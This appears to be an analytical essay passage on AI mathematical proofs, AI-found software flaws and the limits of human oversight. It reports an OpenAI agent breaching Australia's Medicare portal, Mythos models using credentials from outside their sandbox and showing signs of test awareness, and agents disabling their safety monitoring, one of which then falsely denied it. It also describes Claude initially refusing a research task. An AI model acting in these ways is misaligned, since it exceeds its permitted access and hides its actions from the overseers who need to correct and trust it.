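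Several specialists had thought they could prove that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in January 2013 and withdrew it after someone found a gap within days. The mathematician Per Enflo, who helped show in the 1980s that the answer is no in a more general type of space, posted a proof for Hilbert spaces in 2023 that other mathematicians never accepted.

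On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that proves the answer is no. Claude built a counterexample as the limit of transformations on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then showed that any invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction. It read a construction from a related OpenAI result on November 5 and had its own proof by November 14. This looks much like the cumulative culture that may explain human success, except that each step took days or weeks.

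Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the ones before. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the proof in three separate checking programs, and all three accepted it. A computer cannot tell whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant, so people have to check that part. The audit confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the more general spaces where the answer was already known. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes small differences between the two versions of the proof, such as a factor of two in one estimate.

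The theorem is proved, but a person could accept the computer's check without learning why the theorem is true. The formal proof draws on 55,855 definitions and earlier results, which nobody would read through for insight. The five-page version is much more useful for that. Go Check Yourself reports that the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation of it within days. At least one specialist could evidently follow the argument quickly, which points to a gap in finding the proof rather than in understanding it.

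The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. It concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. In 1974 Norman Levinson showed that at least a third of the zeros obey it, and by 2020 others had raised that bound to about 41.6%. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude then raised it to 67.2%. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the full hypothesis. Few problems had attracted so many capable people for so long, and none of them had found a proof.

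It will take longer to learn how well people understand the proof. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of another famous conjecture, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003, and experts took about three years to write full accounts of it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many still felt they didn't know why it was true.

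*A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (Tao, 2026) uses "digestion" to mean the work of absorbing a result. Ducas told Leiden University that mathematics stays usable only if people keep classifying, unifying and comparing what they know, and that AI does not yet do this routinely. If AI systems produce proofs faster than people can digest them, mathematicians may know that thousands of theorems are true without being able to use the ideas behind them, because nobody would have time to study every proof, even if each took only a month to understand.

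### Flaws that people understand but have not fixed

Software already has this problem. Most flaws in programs are easy to explain. For example, a program may fail to check who is asking for a file. But a maintainer still has to confirm each report, write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it.

Suppose volunteers who maintain a program can fix five flaws a week, and AI systems start reporting 20 a week. The backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 780 after a year. If the volunteers work through the reports in order, a report that arrives then will wait about three years. An attacker who finds the same flaw needs only a few days to exploit it. This is a following gap under the definition that includes time, even though the volunteers could understand any single report in an afternoon.

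Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling whoever reported it, and many of the flaws not marked as fixed may be minor. Fixes may have little effect where users are slow to install them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed to AI that uncovers long-standing weaknesses.

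A large number of discoveries does not prove that AI is better than people at finding software flaws, because many of the programs had been examined by few experts. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Epoch found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

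An agent can look for flaws by checking pieces of code independently, but exploiting a flaw often requires combining several steps that achieve nothing until the last one works. A jump in exploitation ability is therefore consistent with agents getting better at long tasks, as the growth in time horizons suggests. It also gives defenders less time, because they can no longer count on a long delay between the discovery of a flaw and a working attack.

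### Access that nobody meant to give

Some AI agents have used access that nobody meant to give them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

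Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports similar behavior in a deliberately weakened test environment, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. However, suspicion of being tested appeared in Mythos 5.2's output more often than in that of other recent Claude models, so its test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

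Data portal breaches are familiar, and officials could have understood this one at once, but they couldn't respond because they didn't know about it for about three months. People who could follow everything an agent does are still in a weak position if they don't observe it, and these officials depended on the company that ran the agent to tell them.

### Persistence or foresight?

A persistent agent can achieve a lot without looking ahead. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 independent attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. An agent that tries every form of access it comes across could cause a breach like the one in Australia this way.

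Evidence of foresight would look different. An agent would show foresight if it spent effort or resources early on for a benefit that depended on a later event, as the scrub jays did when they stored food for the next morning. For example, it might acquire access long before needing it.

The closest thing to public evidence of such a gap may be an AI agent's false denial. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The denial could mean that the agent expected consequences and tried to avoid them, but language models also give false accounts of their own actions when they have nothing to gain. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

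In the AES research, even Claude's persistence came partly from a human researcher. Claude at first refused to work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. It later looked for easy results and tried to switch to a different cipher. In a few short messages, the researcher told it to keep to the target and aim for something worth publishing. Claude then worked for three days before it had the main idea, and produced about a billion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) by the end of the project.

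The mathematical proofs are better evidence of looking ahead, because the purpose of a good construction may not be clear until several steps later, like the bishop's detour in the study that taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters. But a mathematician who drops a failed construction loses only time, so an agent that tries thousands of constructions and keeps the one that works may end up with the same proof as an agent that foresaw how it would end. Trial and error would work less well for seizing control of something that people are guarding, because a failed attempt would alert them.

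### How the cases become public

Companies decide which discoveries to announce. The attacks on HAWK and AES cost about $100,000 each, excluding projects that failed. If only one project in 20 succeeds, each success costs about $2 million. Anthropic disclosed some weaker results, including improvements of less than tenfold on attacks against three other algorithms, but it gave no overall success rate. Companies also have an incentive to withhold incidents, which can bring lawsuits and new rules. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), but outsiders cannot tell what share of all such cases this is.

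Most of the successes also have answers that someone can check, such as whether a forged signature works, a seed matches, or Lean accepts a proof. An agent can test thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones before any person sees them. Long-term strategy has no such test, as Barak and Edelman noted, so a large advantage in cryptography and mathematics is weak evidence of an advantage in strategy.

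A long covert plan that succeeded might leave no record, so the lack of a known case is only limited evidence that none has happened. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI agent has carried out such a plan. Finding none should lower that estimate to about 5% if investigators would notice half of these plans, but only to about 9.5% if they would notice one in 20.
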